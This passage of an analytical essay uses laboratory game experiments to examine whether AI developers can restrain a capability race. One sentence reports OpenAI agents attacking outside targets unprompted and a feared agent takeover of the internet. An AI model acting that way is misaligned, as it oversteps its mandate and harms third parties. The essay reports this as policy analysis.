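Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a small version of such a race for money. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The participants played in anonymous pairs, each acting as a company racing the other for "technological supremacy", and could not talk to or fine each other.

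In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also receive a small payment each round, which is 1 unit each if both choose Safe and 2 each if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After round five, every round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game averages nine rounds. Whoever has moved further at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie get 50 each.

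At the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of this is the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. The loser faces no such risk. If the players tie, each faces their own risk, and a setback costs a player their half of the prize and all their other earnings.

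Here is what each player can expect from a race that lasts exactly nine rounds.

| What the players do | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| One plays Unsafe once, the other never | 109 and 8.6 | 103 and 8.6 | 99 and 8.6 |
| One always Unsafe, the other never | 109 and 5.4 | 49 and 5.4 | 12 and 5.4 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |

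Two Safe players each earn 59 units: 9 in round payments and 50 from the split prize. If one of them takes a single shortcut, that player wins by half a step and has 110.4 units at stake: 2.4 from the Unsafe round, 8 from the Safe rounds and the 100-unit prize. One Unsafe round in nine carries a setback risk of about 6.7 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 10 percent when it is 90 percent. The player's expected earnings are therefore about 103 units in the first case and 99 in the second, well above the 59 from playing Safe throughout.

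The rival loses 50.4 of 59 units to the shortcut, or about 85 percent. In the commons game, a player who cheats as much as possible reduces each other player's payoff by about 7 percent. Commons players can scold a cheat and carry on, as Ostrom's groups did, but a racer overtaken just before the end has almost nothing left to protect. If the rival sees the shortcut in time and copies it once, the two finish level again. At the higher maximum risks, each then expects 56 or 54 units, so the first racer gains nothing by taking the shortcut.

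The table also shows how much the game players face depends on their options. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, both players do slightly better if they are always Unsafe, so there is no dilemma. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that a dilemma appears above about 13 percent. If players could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, the 60 and 90 percent versions would be stag hunts, because a player facing a Safe rival would rather share the prize safely than win it at such a risk. But players can also take a single shortcut, which keeps most of the prize for little of the risk, so a player facing a Safe rival is again tempted to be Unsafe.

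The option of taking small shortcuts weakens any argument that AI developers are in a stag hunt because reckless racing would be suicidal. The models behind that argument usually offer two choices, to race or to refrain. Real developers can also cut a week of testing, which might add only a little danger and still put them ahead. Two companies might not want to race all out and still be unable to trust each other not to cut that week.

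The players chose Unsafe in 58 percent of decisions after the first round. The researchers had preregistered two hypotheses, and the results supported neither. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the rates were almost identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 percent. They also expected a player's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

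They added the 10 percent version later, and Unsafe play was higher in it, at 64 percent. One figure caption in the paper reverses this, but the table of averages is clear. The groups are hard to compare because all three played at different times, and 69 percent of the 10 percent group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were not statistically significant.

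They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The next table gives the main coefficients from their fullest model. A positive coefficient means Unsafe play was more likely.

| Predictor | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played Unsafe in the previous round, player did not | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead, when both had just played Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player had just played Unsafe | 0.466 | 0.011 |
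| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| 60% maximum risk instead of 10% | −0.132 | not significant |
| 90% maximum risk instead of 10% | −0.191 | not significant |

The coefficients are in log-odds, so a coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of Unsafe play by about 1.8. If a player had a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe, that chance would be about 65 percent after the rival played Unsafe.

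The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being one step further ahead lowers an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 43 percent, but only if both players have just played Safe. If the player has just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, the combined coefficient is +0.17, so being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. The position effect also shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant when the model leaves out the first-round choice. In a simpler model with a single position coefficient for all situations, that coefficient is slightly positive.

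The effect of the rival's last move is more robust, though not completely. In the preregistered model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks. But a pair's general level can also be high because the players provoked each other early on, and in that case the model removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

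Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge several limits to their study. They found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and each player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the coefficients do not show that one move caused the next. The race was short and had only two players. Everyone faced the same competition, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without a rival. Their simulations of populations of players who imitate successful strategies reproduced the general pattern across risk levels, but used only four simple strategies and a good deal of added noise.

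The most important limit for the argument about AI developers is that the risk was private, since a setback hurt only a winner who had taken shortcuts. A player who chose Safe might have been protecting their own prize, so the 42 percent share of Safe choices does not measure restraint. Sharing the risk would not by itself remove the temptation to take shortcuts, because a selfish player who took one against a Safe rival would still expect about 103 or 99 units. But it could make people who care about their rivals more careful.

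Like the groups in the baseline commons sessions, the players also had none of the things that helped commons groups most. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments and a coordinated slowdown to later versions, which would show whether such arrangements can hold when half a step decides who gets the prize.

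## Payoffs that come once and cannot be undone

A selfish player may hold back because the others can punish cheating later. In a race with a single prize, the losers may be unable to punish the winner, who no longer needs anything from them. How much this matters depends on the size of the prize and on how long the rivalry would otherwise last.

### When retaliation is enough

Suppose two developers face the prisoner's dilemma round after round. In each round, both earn $R$ if both restrain and $P$ if both race. If only one races, the one that races earns $T$, the temptation payoff, and the other earns $S$, the lowest of the four. Both follow the grim trigger strategy from the token game, restraining until somebody races and then racing in every later round.

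A developer that keeps to this plan earns $R$ in every round, or $R/(1-\delta)$ over the expected life of the game. One that races now earns $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Restraint therefore pays if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With $T=10$, $R=6$ and $P=2$, δ must be at least 4/8, or 0.5, so the game must last two rounds on average. If $T$ rises to 100, δ must be at least 94/98, or about 0.96, and the game must last 24 or 25 rounds on average. If each round is a new generation of models, released every six months, the developers would have to expect about twelve more years of rivalry.

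A large temptation can also make taking turns defecting better for both players than joint restraint. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that the usual definition of the dilemma often requires $2R$ to exceed $T+S$ to rule this out. With $T$ at 100 and $S$ at 0, players who alternate average 50 each per round, while joint restraint gives them 6 each.

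They can't take turns at a prize that comes only once. Let one defection win the contest for good, and let $W$ be the expected prize, meaning everything the defector can expect to gain from then on. Nobody can retaliate, so $P$ drops out and restraint pays only if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge W.$$

With $R=6$ and $\delta=0.95$, restraint is worth 120. A prize of 100 is not worth grabbing, but a prize of 150 is.

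If $W$ is a fixed sum, the value of joint restraint will exceed it when δ is high enough. But if the winner earns 10 in every round from then on, the prize is worth $10/(1-\delta)$, which is larger than the $6/(1-\delta)$ from joint restraint whatever δ is. More patience doesn't help in this case because it raises both values in the same proportion.

The formula also assumes that the rival will never grab the prize first. Suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of doing so between any two rounds, which would leave the other developer with nothing. Restraint is then worth $6/(1-0.95\times0.95)$, or about 62, so grabbing the prize of 100 becomes the better choice. Each developer may therefore defect only because it suspects that the other will defect first.

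### What people do when the end is near

People respond to how long they expect a game to continue, roughly as the theory predicts. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. In the other half, the players knew the exact number of rounds, which Dal Bó chose to match the average lengths of the games with the die.

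The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated, leaving out each player's first three games of each type. The last two columns compare the final round of the fixed game with the same round of the random game.

| Expected length | First round, random end | First round, known end | Same later round, random end | Last round, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 31 | 13 | 26 | 7 |
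| 4 rounds | 46 | 35 | 35 | 11 |

In one-shot games about 10 percent cooperated, so people in a known last round behaved much as if they had never met before.

Dal Bó also used two similar-looking sets of payoffs. According to the formula, mutual cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.45 with the first set and at least 0.54 with the second. When δ was 0.5, both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds with the first set and in 3 percent with the second. Mutual cooperation was more common when δ was above the threshold, but even then it didn't occur in most rounds.

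Dal Bó and Fréchette found the same thing on a larger scale when they pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants who each played many repeated games. By the seventh game, 14 percent cooperated in the first round when δ was below the level the formula requires, and 49 percent did when it was high enough. So for experienced players, a long enough future is nearly necessary for cooperation but far from sufficient.

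One reason is that the formula leaves out $S$, the payoff of a player who restrains alone. The formula takes for granted that the other player will start by cooperating. If a player thinks the other is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or to defect always, restraint pays only if

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R+P-S}{T-S}.$$

With the first set of numbers above, this gives 0.6 instead of 0.5 when $S=0$, and 0.87 when $S=-20$. In one surveyed game with a δ of 0.875, the lone cooperator's loss was small and 86 percent cooperated in the first round. In another with the same δ, that loss was about ten times as large, the temptation was slightly larger, and roughly a third cooperated. A developer that holds back while a rival takes a permanent lead could lose nearly everything it has, so this second condition seems more relevant to AI companies.

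The survey's better figures are also hard to apply to anyone who plays only once. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in people's first repeated game, and by 61 points in their fifteenth. The participants learned the value of a long future by playing and then starting afresh with somebody else. Frontier developers can't start afresh, so although their managers have presumably learned something from other long business relationships, they have had no practice at this particular game.

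Cooperation can start high and still collapse when everyone knows which round is the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had students play up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Late in the session, in the eight-round games with the milder temptation to defect, close to 90 percent cooperated in the first round and very few in the last. Most players had settled on cooperating up to a certain round and defecting from then on. The best reply to such a plan is to defect one round sooner. Players slowly discovered this, and the most common point of first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games.

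At that speed, the defection that backward induction predicts takes a very long time to spread back to the first round. Embrey and colleagues fitted a model of how each student learned and ran it for 1,000 games, after which more than 80 percent of the simulated students still cooperated in the first round. In the four-round games with the stronger temptation, however, first-round cooperation fell quickly to about 20 percent.

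These results count against the idea that restraint among developers must fail today because some future model will be decisive. People reason back from a distant end much less ruthlessly than the theory predicts. But the results also suggest that if AI development has a final round, restraint would be weakest then, when the models will probably be most dangerous. Cooperation might also unravel faster than it did among the students, because a student who defected one round early gained only a few cents, while a developer that moves one round early might win the whole contest.

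A common reply is that some people cooperate even when there are no future rounds. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) mention this as a familiar finding in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Concern for fairness or for the other player could explain it. In Dal Bó's one-shot games, the share of people who cooperated fell from 26 percent in the first match to 5 percent by the tenth.

The first figure may be the better guide of the two, even if it reflects beginners' confusion, because developers would be beginners too. It still isn't high, since if 26 percent of people cooperate, both members of a random pair do so about 7 percent of the time. The temptation to defect was also small. A student who cooperated with another cooperator gave up only 12 to 18 cents by doing so. According to the survey, cooperation falls as the temptation grows, and no experimenter has offered a temptation on the scale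 of leading the AI industry.

### When the loss is shared

Irreversibility can also help restraint. In the example with $T=100$, $R=6$ and $P=2$, racing is worth about 138 and restraint 120 when δ is 0.95, which is slightly too low for the threat of retaliation to deter racing. If racing also carries a one in five chance of a disaster that leaves the racer with nothing, it is worth only about 110, and restraint becomes the better choice.

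In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether a shared danger has this effect, in a paper called *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Players in groups of six started with €40 each and chose in each of ten rounds whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the group paid in at least €120 altogether, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing that money, with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent depending on the group.

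Half of the ten groups facing the 90 percent risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. A player who pays a fair share keeps €20 for certain. If the group fails, a player who paid nothing keeps, on average, €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Missing the target was therefore financially reasonable for the groups facing a 10 percent risk. The failures at 90 percent are more worrying, because those groups lost most of their savings to avoid a cost they could easily afford.

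Milinski's players could not talk to each other. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let theirs make proposals and pledges, and found that this nearly solved the problem as long as everyone knew how much the group had to contribute to avoid a loss. Groups of ten students bought poker chips for a common pool. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents and another ten at €1, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, everyone proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

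With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In half of the 20 groups, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, but this uncertainty made no difference. In another 20 groups, the threshold could be between 100 and 200 chips, and the computer drew it only after everyone had paid. All 20 of these groups suffered the loss. Sixteen had bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four had at most a one-in-five chance of avoiding it.

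In the groups where only the threshold was uncertain, members proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged 15.8 each, more than people who knew the threshold. But they then bought only 77 chips per group.

If the threshold is exactly 150 chips and the others have bought 135, a player who stops at 14 instead of 15 saves less than a euro and loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets 5 cents from the pool, but the chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would like the others to buy it.

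When the loss is €15, an expensive chip is worth buying if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction with five ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
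|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match figures from the 2012 experiment and appear to come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the middle rows, where the contrast is striking. The six less successful groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the loss, while every group in the third row was certain to suffer it. The players' honesty also changed with their incentives. Players outside the dividing line said afterwards that they had made pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

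Later experiments soften the result somewhat. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a version with ten rounds, so players could see whether the others were keeping their pledges. Nine groups in ten reached the expected threshold when they knew it, and three in ten when they didn't. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups got a surprise warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. Narrowing it by 90 percent raised the success rate to seven in ten, though with only ten groups this could be chance. Narrowing it by 70 percent hardly helped.

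In a follow-up with 750 people, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell found that uncertainty about the threshold lowered contributions when the target was about three quarters of what the players owned, but made no significant difference when the target was half. So an unknown threshold ruins cooperation only when safety requires a large share of what people own and each person's extra effort changes little.

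### Developers who disagree about the danger

People disagree about whether an AI disaster would cost billions of dollars or end the human race. The poker-chip experiment suggests that this disagreement need not prevent restraint, provided that even the milder outcome is bad enough. Disagreement about how capable a model must be before it is dangerous is a much greater obstacle to restraint.

Disagreement among developers is hardest to settle when payoffs come once and cannot be undone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He wants an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability", but does not say where those levels are. The closest he comes to a date is his worry that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, if such agents became more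 capable and still behaved as badly as the OpenAI agents that had recently attacked outside targets without being asked to.

In the experiments, all players at least had the same information about the range and knew that a threshold existed. If a player thought there was only an even chance that one existed, the expected loss prevented by each chip would be halved, and the dividing line would fall from 15.8 chips to 7.9. The range from 145 to 155, where four groups in ten were completely safe, is 10 chips wide and would now be above that line.

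The poker players could also make up for a sceptic. With a known threshold of 150 and a limit of 20 chips each, eight players can save a group in which two contribute nothing. Developers may not be able to do this, because if a single sufficiently capable model can cause the disaster, four companies can't prevent it by stopping short of the threshold when a fifth goes past it. The company with the most optimistic estimate then decides for everybody, and that estimate will tend to be too optimistic even if the companies' estimates are right on average.

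An agreed limit would give developers a definite target, but that alone does not restore the incentive. The groups in the 2012 experiment proposed a target of about 166 chips but contributed less than half of it, because falling short carries no penalty unless somebody imposes one. Barrett and Dannenberg draw this conclusion for the climate, and point to the trade restrictions that help enforce the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

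The contributions people made under uncertainty were mostly cheap. In the 2012 groups where only the threshold was uncertain, the most common contribution was ten chips, the number available at 10 cents each. The equivalent might be AI companies all adopting inexpensive safety tests but none delaying a profitable model by half a year.

There are two reasons to be less gloomy. The first is that incidents can act as warnings, although the warning in the laboratory worked best when it located the threshold quite precisely, and one alarming incident shows only that the danger is closer than people thought. The second is that safety work could move the AI threshold by making a more capable model safe to run, whereas nature or a random draw fixed the threshold in these games. A developer that funds such work and shares it reduces what it and its rivals must give up to stay within the limit, and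 the 2026 results suggest that people cope better with uncertainty when the target costs less to reach.

### Whether AI competition has a final round

The argument for a decisive lead starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason. Faster progress does not by itself lengthen the leader's head start. If two developers follow the same path and one is three months behind, it stays three months behind however fast they both go. But the faster they go, the larger the gap in capability those three months represent. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19 percent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader has eight times the capability of its rival.

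Even that does not end the contest until the leader uses it to stop the rival from continuing. The leader might take nearly all the customers and investment, or help a government disable the rival's systems. The first would take time, and the second is as much a political decision as a technical one. A government might also refuse to leave such power with a company, which would make the company's prize smaller than it hoped.

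In their ordinary business, however, AI developers deal with each other repeatedly. They release new models every few months, business customers can switch suppliers, and a company that breaks a promise has to deal with the same regulators and rivals the following year. This gives the others ways to retaliate. In his proposal, Amodei seems to assume that the rivalry will continue, since he says developers would not lose their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing.

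This question can affect developers even if they haven't settled it. If $T=10$, $R=6$, $P=2$ and $\delta=0.9$, restraint is worth 60. Racing is worth 28 if the rival can retaliate, and 100 if it wins a permanent lead that pays 10 a round. A selfish developer then races only if it thinks the chance of a permanent lead is above 44 percent. If the permanent lead is worth 1,000 instead, a chance of just over 3 percent is enough to make it race. A developer can therefore think a permanent lead very unlikely and still be unwilling to hold back.

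Splitting the decision into smaller ones would help. If developers promise to stop for two years, one that secretly cheats gains a two-year lead, and the others may find out too late. If they agree to wait one month at a time, a cheater gains only a month before the others can respond, which makes the game closer to the repeated games in which people do cooperate. A month's lead means about 6 percent more capability if capability doubles every year, but 100 percent more if it doubles every month. In the faster case, the agreement would need much shorter steps, and rivals would have to notice a breach within days.

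## Few competitors

Companies are more likely to notice a rival's breach within days if they have only a few rivals to watch. A deal among four companies also needs far fewer relationships to go well than a deal among ten, since four companies form six pairs and ten form 45. And a small group is less likely to include somebody who won't cooperate on any terms. If a quarter of people are pure egoists, about a third of random groups of four contain none, compared with a tenth of groups of eight.

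One defector does more damage in a small group. If one farmer in a hundred pumps too much groundwater, the other 99 can still save most of it, and each will hardly notice the loss. If one of four AI developers races, the other three lose customers to it and may have given up money for almost nothing.

### Headcount and the return on a contribution

Economists long assumed that larger groups are worse at paying for public goods. This could be because each member gets less back from a contribution or because of group size itself, and experimenters can separate the two. In a public goods game, the marginal per-capita return is what each member receives when somebody contributes a dollar. It was 50 cents in the four-player game with the doubled pot. If six more players join and the pot is still doubled, the return drops to 20 cents. If the experimenter multiplies the pot by five instead, the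 return stays at 50 cents and only the number of players changes.

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. The larger groups did worse when each member's return from contributing fell as the group grew. When that return stayed the same, size made no significant difference.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100 people in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*. Few laboratories can seat that many, so most of the students logged in separately for ten rounds, each lasting several days, and earned up to three extra points on their course grade instead of cash. With a return of 30 cents, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. With a return of 75 cents, group size made no visible difference. In three sessions, 40 people played for cash in one sitting and contributed even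 more than the groups of 40 that played for grade points, so the unusual reward doesn't explain the result.

A likely reason is that a large group has much more to gain if the return stays the same. The table gives each member's gain per round, in experimental dollars, when everybody contributes everything instead of nothing.

| Group size | Return of 30 cents | Return of 75 cents |
|---|---|---|
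| 4 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| 40 | 5.50 | 14.50 |
| 100 | 14.50 | 37.00 |

If each dollar contributed returns 30 cents to every member of the group, contributors get back more than they put in only when there are at least four of them. In a group of four, everyone has to contribute. If one defects, the other three get back only 90 cents on the dollar and would have done better to keep their money. In a group of 100, any four contributors are enough. If the return is 75 cents, two are enough in a group of any size.

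Suppose that a delay costs an AI developer $1 billion and reduces every developer's expected losses from a disaster by $300 million. If there are four developers, they gain from slowing down only if all four do it. If the reduction is $750 million, any two gain by slowing down together, whatever the others do. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A new competitor may matter mainly because it changes how much each delay reduces expected losses. If a fifth company can cause the same disaster alone, a delay by any of the other four protects them less.

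The large groups showed only limited restraint, though. Groups of 100 contributed roughly 30 to 40 percent of their tokens. Isaac and colleagues show individual contributions for members of two such groups, and more than a third of those members gave nothing in the last round.

### Sellers in a market

Members of a public goods group aren't competing for customers, so experimental markets are a closer comparison. In a Cournot market, each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The eight-player commons game is such a market under another name. Its payoff formula can be rewritten as

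$$u_i = 5e + x_i(18 - 0.25X),$$

which is what a seller earns if the price is 23 cents minus a quarter of a cent per unit sold, and each unit costs 5 cents to make. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold back output, or keep prices up, without an explicit agreement.

In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) ran Cournot markets with two to five sellers. They found some collusion with two sellers and roughly the selfish output with three. Markets with four or five sellers were never collusive and typically produced the selfish amount or more. On a scale where 0 is the selfish price and 100 is the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit, prices averaged about 40 with two sellers, 3 with three, 7 with four and −11 with five.

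These markets lasted only 25 rounds, so perhaps the larger ones needed more time to become collusive. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Markets with two sellers slowly became collusive, but no market with four sellers stayed collusive.

Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two of their own, which had 368 participants. They conclude that collusion falls from two firms to three and again from three to four. The average scores for two, three and four firms, on the same scale, were about 83, 61 and 43 when identical firms set prices, and about 63, 40 and 28 when they set quantities. The drop from three to four is less certain, because earlier studies had not confirmed it and scores varied more between markets of the same size than between the two averages.

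Four sellers did much better here than in the earlier markets. They played 60 rounds and saw each competitor's price, output and profit, which may have helped. So "four are many" fits some markets but is not a general rule. It is also unclear how well this result would carry over to unequal rivals. Davies and Olczak (2008) found that both the experiments and the European Commission's merger decisions pointed to tacit collusion only between two fairly similar firms.

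Numbers matter more when a small advantage wins all the customers. Suppose everyone buys from the cheapest of $N$ sellers. If they all keep the price high, each gets $1/N$ of the profit. A seller who undercuts the others slightly gets the whole profit for one round, and the price war that follows leaves nobody any. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, set out this comparison, which implies that holding the price pays only if

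$$\delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

The sellers must therefore expect the game to last at least $N$ rounds. The next table compares this threshold with the one for the commons game, assuming commons players have as many tokens as they want to use.

| Players | Share of the possible surplus that selfish commons players earn | Lowest δ for restraint in the commons | Lowest δ in price competition |
|---|---|---|---|
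| 2 | 89% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 40% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 33% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If each round is a six-month generation of models, four developers in price competition must expect about two more years of rivalry, and ten must expect five. The second column shows another advantage of having few players. Two selfish players leave most of the commons intact without exercising restraint, because each bears half the damage from overuse.

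Different incentives can explain why cooperation fell with more sellers in the market experiments, while larger groups did no worse in public goods games. A new seller shares the same customers, so each seller's reward for cooperating shrinks while the temptation to take the whole market stays the same. In the public goods games with a fixed return, an extra member made cooperation more valuable and left the temptation unchanged. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) supports this explanation, since the number of firms had no direct effect once the researchers held the incentives to collude constant.

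AI developers' situation has elements of both. If a fifth company enters, avoiding a catastrophe is worth no less to the other four. But each company has a smaller share of the market, and one that abandons restraint can take customers from four rivals instead of three.

### What ended real cartels

Real companies have often agreed to restrain themselves, usually to raise prices. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed many studies of cartels, groups of producers that agree to limit competition. The average cartel lasted about five years, though many collapsed within a year and some survived for decades. Cheating ended some, but more often outsiders entered the market or members had trouble renegotiating the deal when conditions changed. Entry became more likely over time because high prices gave outsiders a reason to build factories.

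Some cartels lasted despite having many members. In Richard Posner's sample of American cases, 52 percent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. But the large cartels almost always relied on a trade association, and prosecutors may be more likely to catch cartels with many members. In three other studies in the review, cartels lasted longer when their members controlled more of the market. For AI, the equivalent would be the share of capable developers inside an agreement, which could be low even if the agreement had many members.

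Some cartels also got better with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for about a decade with little success, formed a better organized cartel in 1894, and in 1906 started another that lasted fifty years. In later work on prosecuted international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow report that members' financial trouble was an important cause of breakup, while market interest rates mattered little. A developer that needs money this year may likewise be unable to wait for the benefits of going slowly.

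The cartel record probably makes restraint look easier than it would be for AI developers. A cartel raises its members' profits at their customers' expense, so every member has a reason to keep it going. A developer that delays a model loses sales, while everyone benefits from the lower risk, including rivals that didn't delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei adds that responsible conduct attracts recruits, and sometimes customers, which pushes other companies to copy it. These benefits offset some of the loss, though it's hard to say how much.

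A joint slowdown could also be profitable if companies are spending heavily just to keep up with one another, or if it brings rules that keep newcomers out. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspects the companies want such rules. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposals would look like a bid for regulatory capture (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If he is right, the slowdown would resemble a cartel and might last longer for that reason, but less of it would count as restraint.

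### Three, four or dozens

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, is a plausible fourth. Leaders of all four companies endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. That was quick agreement for bitter rivals, but they had not settled what "slow" meant. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models.

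China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance, and companies from other industries can join them. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows how quickly a company outside any agreement can win users. It doesn't show that Meituan is at the frontier, because popularity on a marketplace depends on price as well as ability.

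Many of the followers release open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of abilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. The real gap may be longer, since leading companies could have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

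The followers are also close enough to the leaders to take business from them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If the leaders hold back their next models, some customers can switch to a follower's.

### How long the leaders can wait

Suppose the leaders are three months ahead and drop to half speed while the followers carry on as before. The followers catch up after six months, during which the leaders make three months' progress. If the leaders drop to a quarter of their speed, the followers catch up after four months, during which the leaders make one month's progress. Either way, the slowdown delays the frontier by three months, the length of the original lead, and after that the frontier advances at the followers' speed.

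Amodei accepts this limit for democracies, arguing that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. But his first essay on pacing asked for an extra year or two, and 93 days is about a quarter of a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably require international coordination. The limit is somewhat looser if followers learn from the leaders' products, because they would slow down too.

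Anthropic has so far given up little of whatever lead it may have. It delayed one large training run by six weeks while other research continued. The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

The number of companies that must agree therefore depends on what restraint is supposed to achieve. An agreement among the three or four leaders is enough to delay the first appearance of a dangerous capability by a few weeks. To prevent anyone from having it for a year, the agreement must include every company that could develop it in that time, which at present lags means Moonshot, Amazon and probably several others as well. Even three or four is more than two, the number at which sellers in experiments most reliably hold back without talking. Talking can help, since Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*,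 found that it raised profits for any number of firms.

Governments could reduce the number of parties to an agreement by negotiating for their companies. Levenstein and Suslow describe a European steel cartel whose members were four to eight countries, each represented by a national association. An agreement between the United States and China would have only two parties, if each could control its own developers. In September, Berkowitz saw no sign that China was changing its mind in a similar way. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but a hotline does not limit how fast anyone can develop AI.

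## Large and unequal stakes

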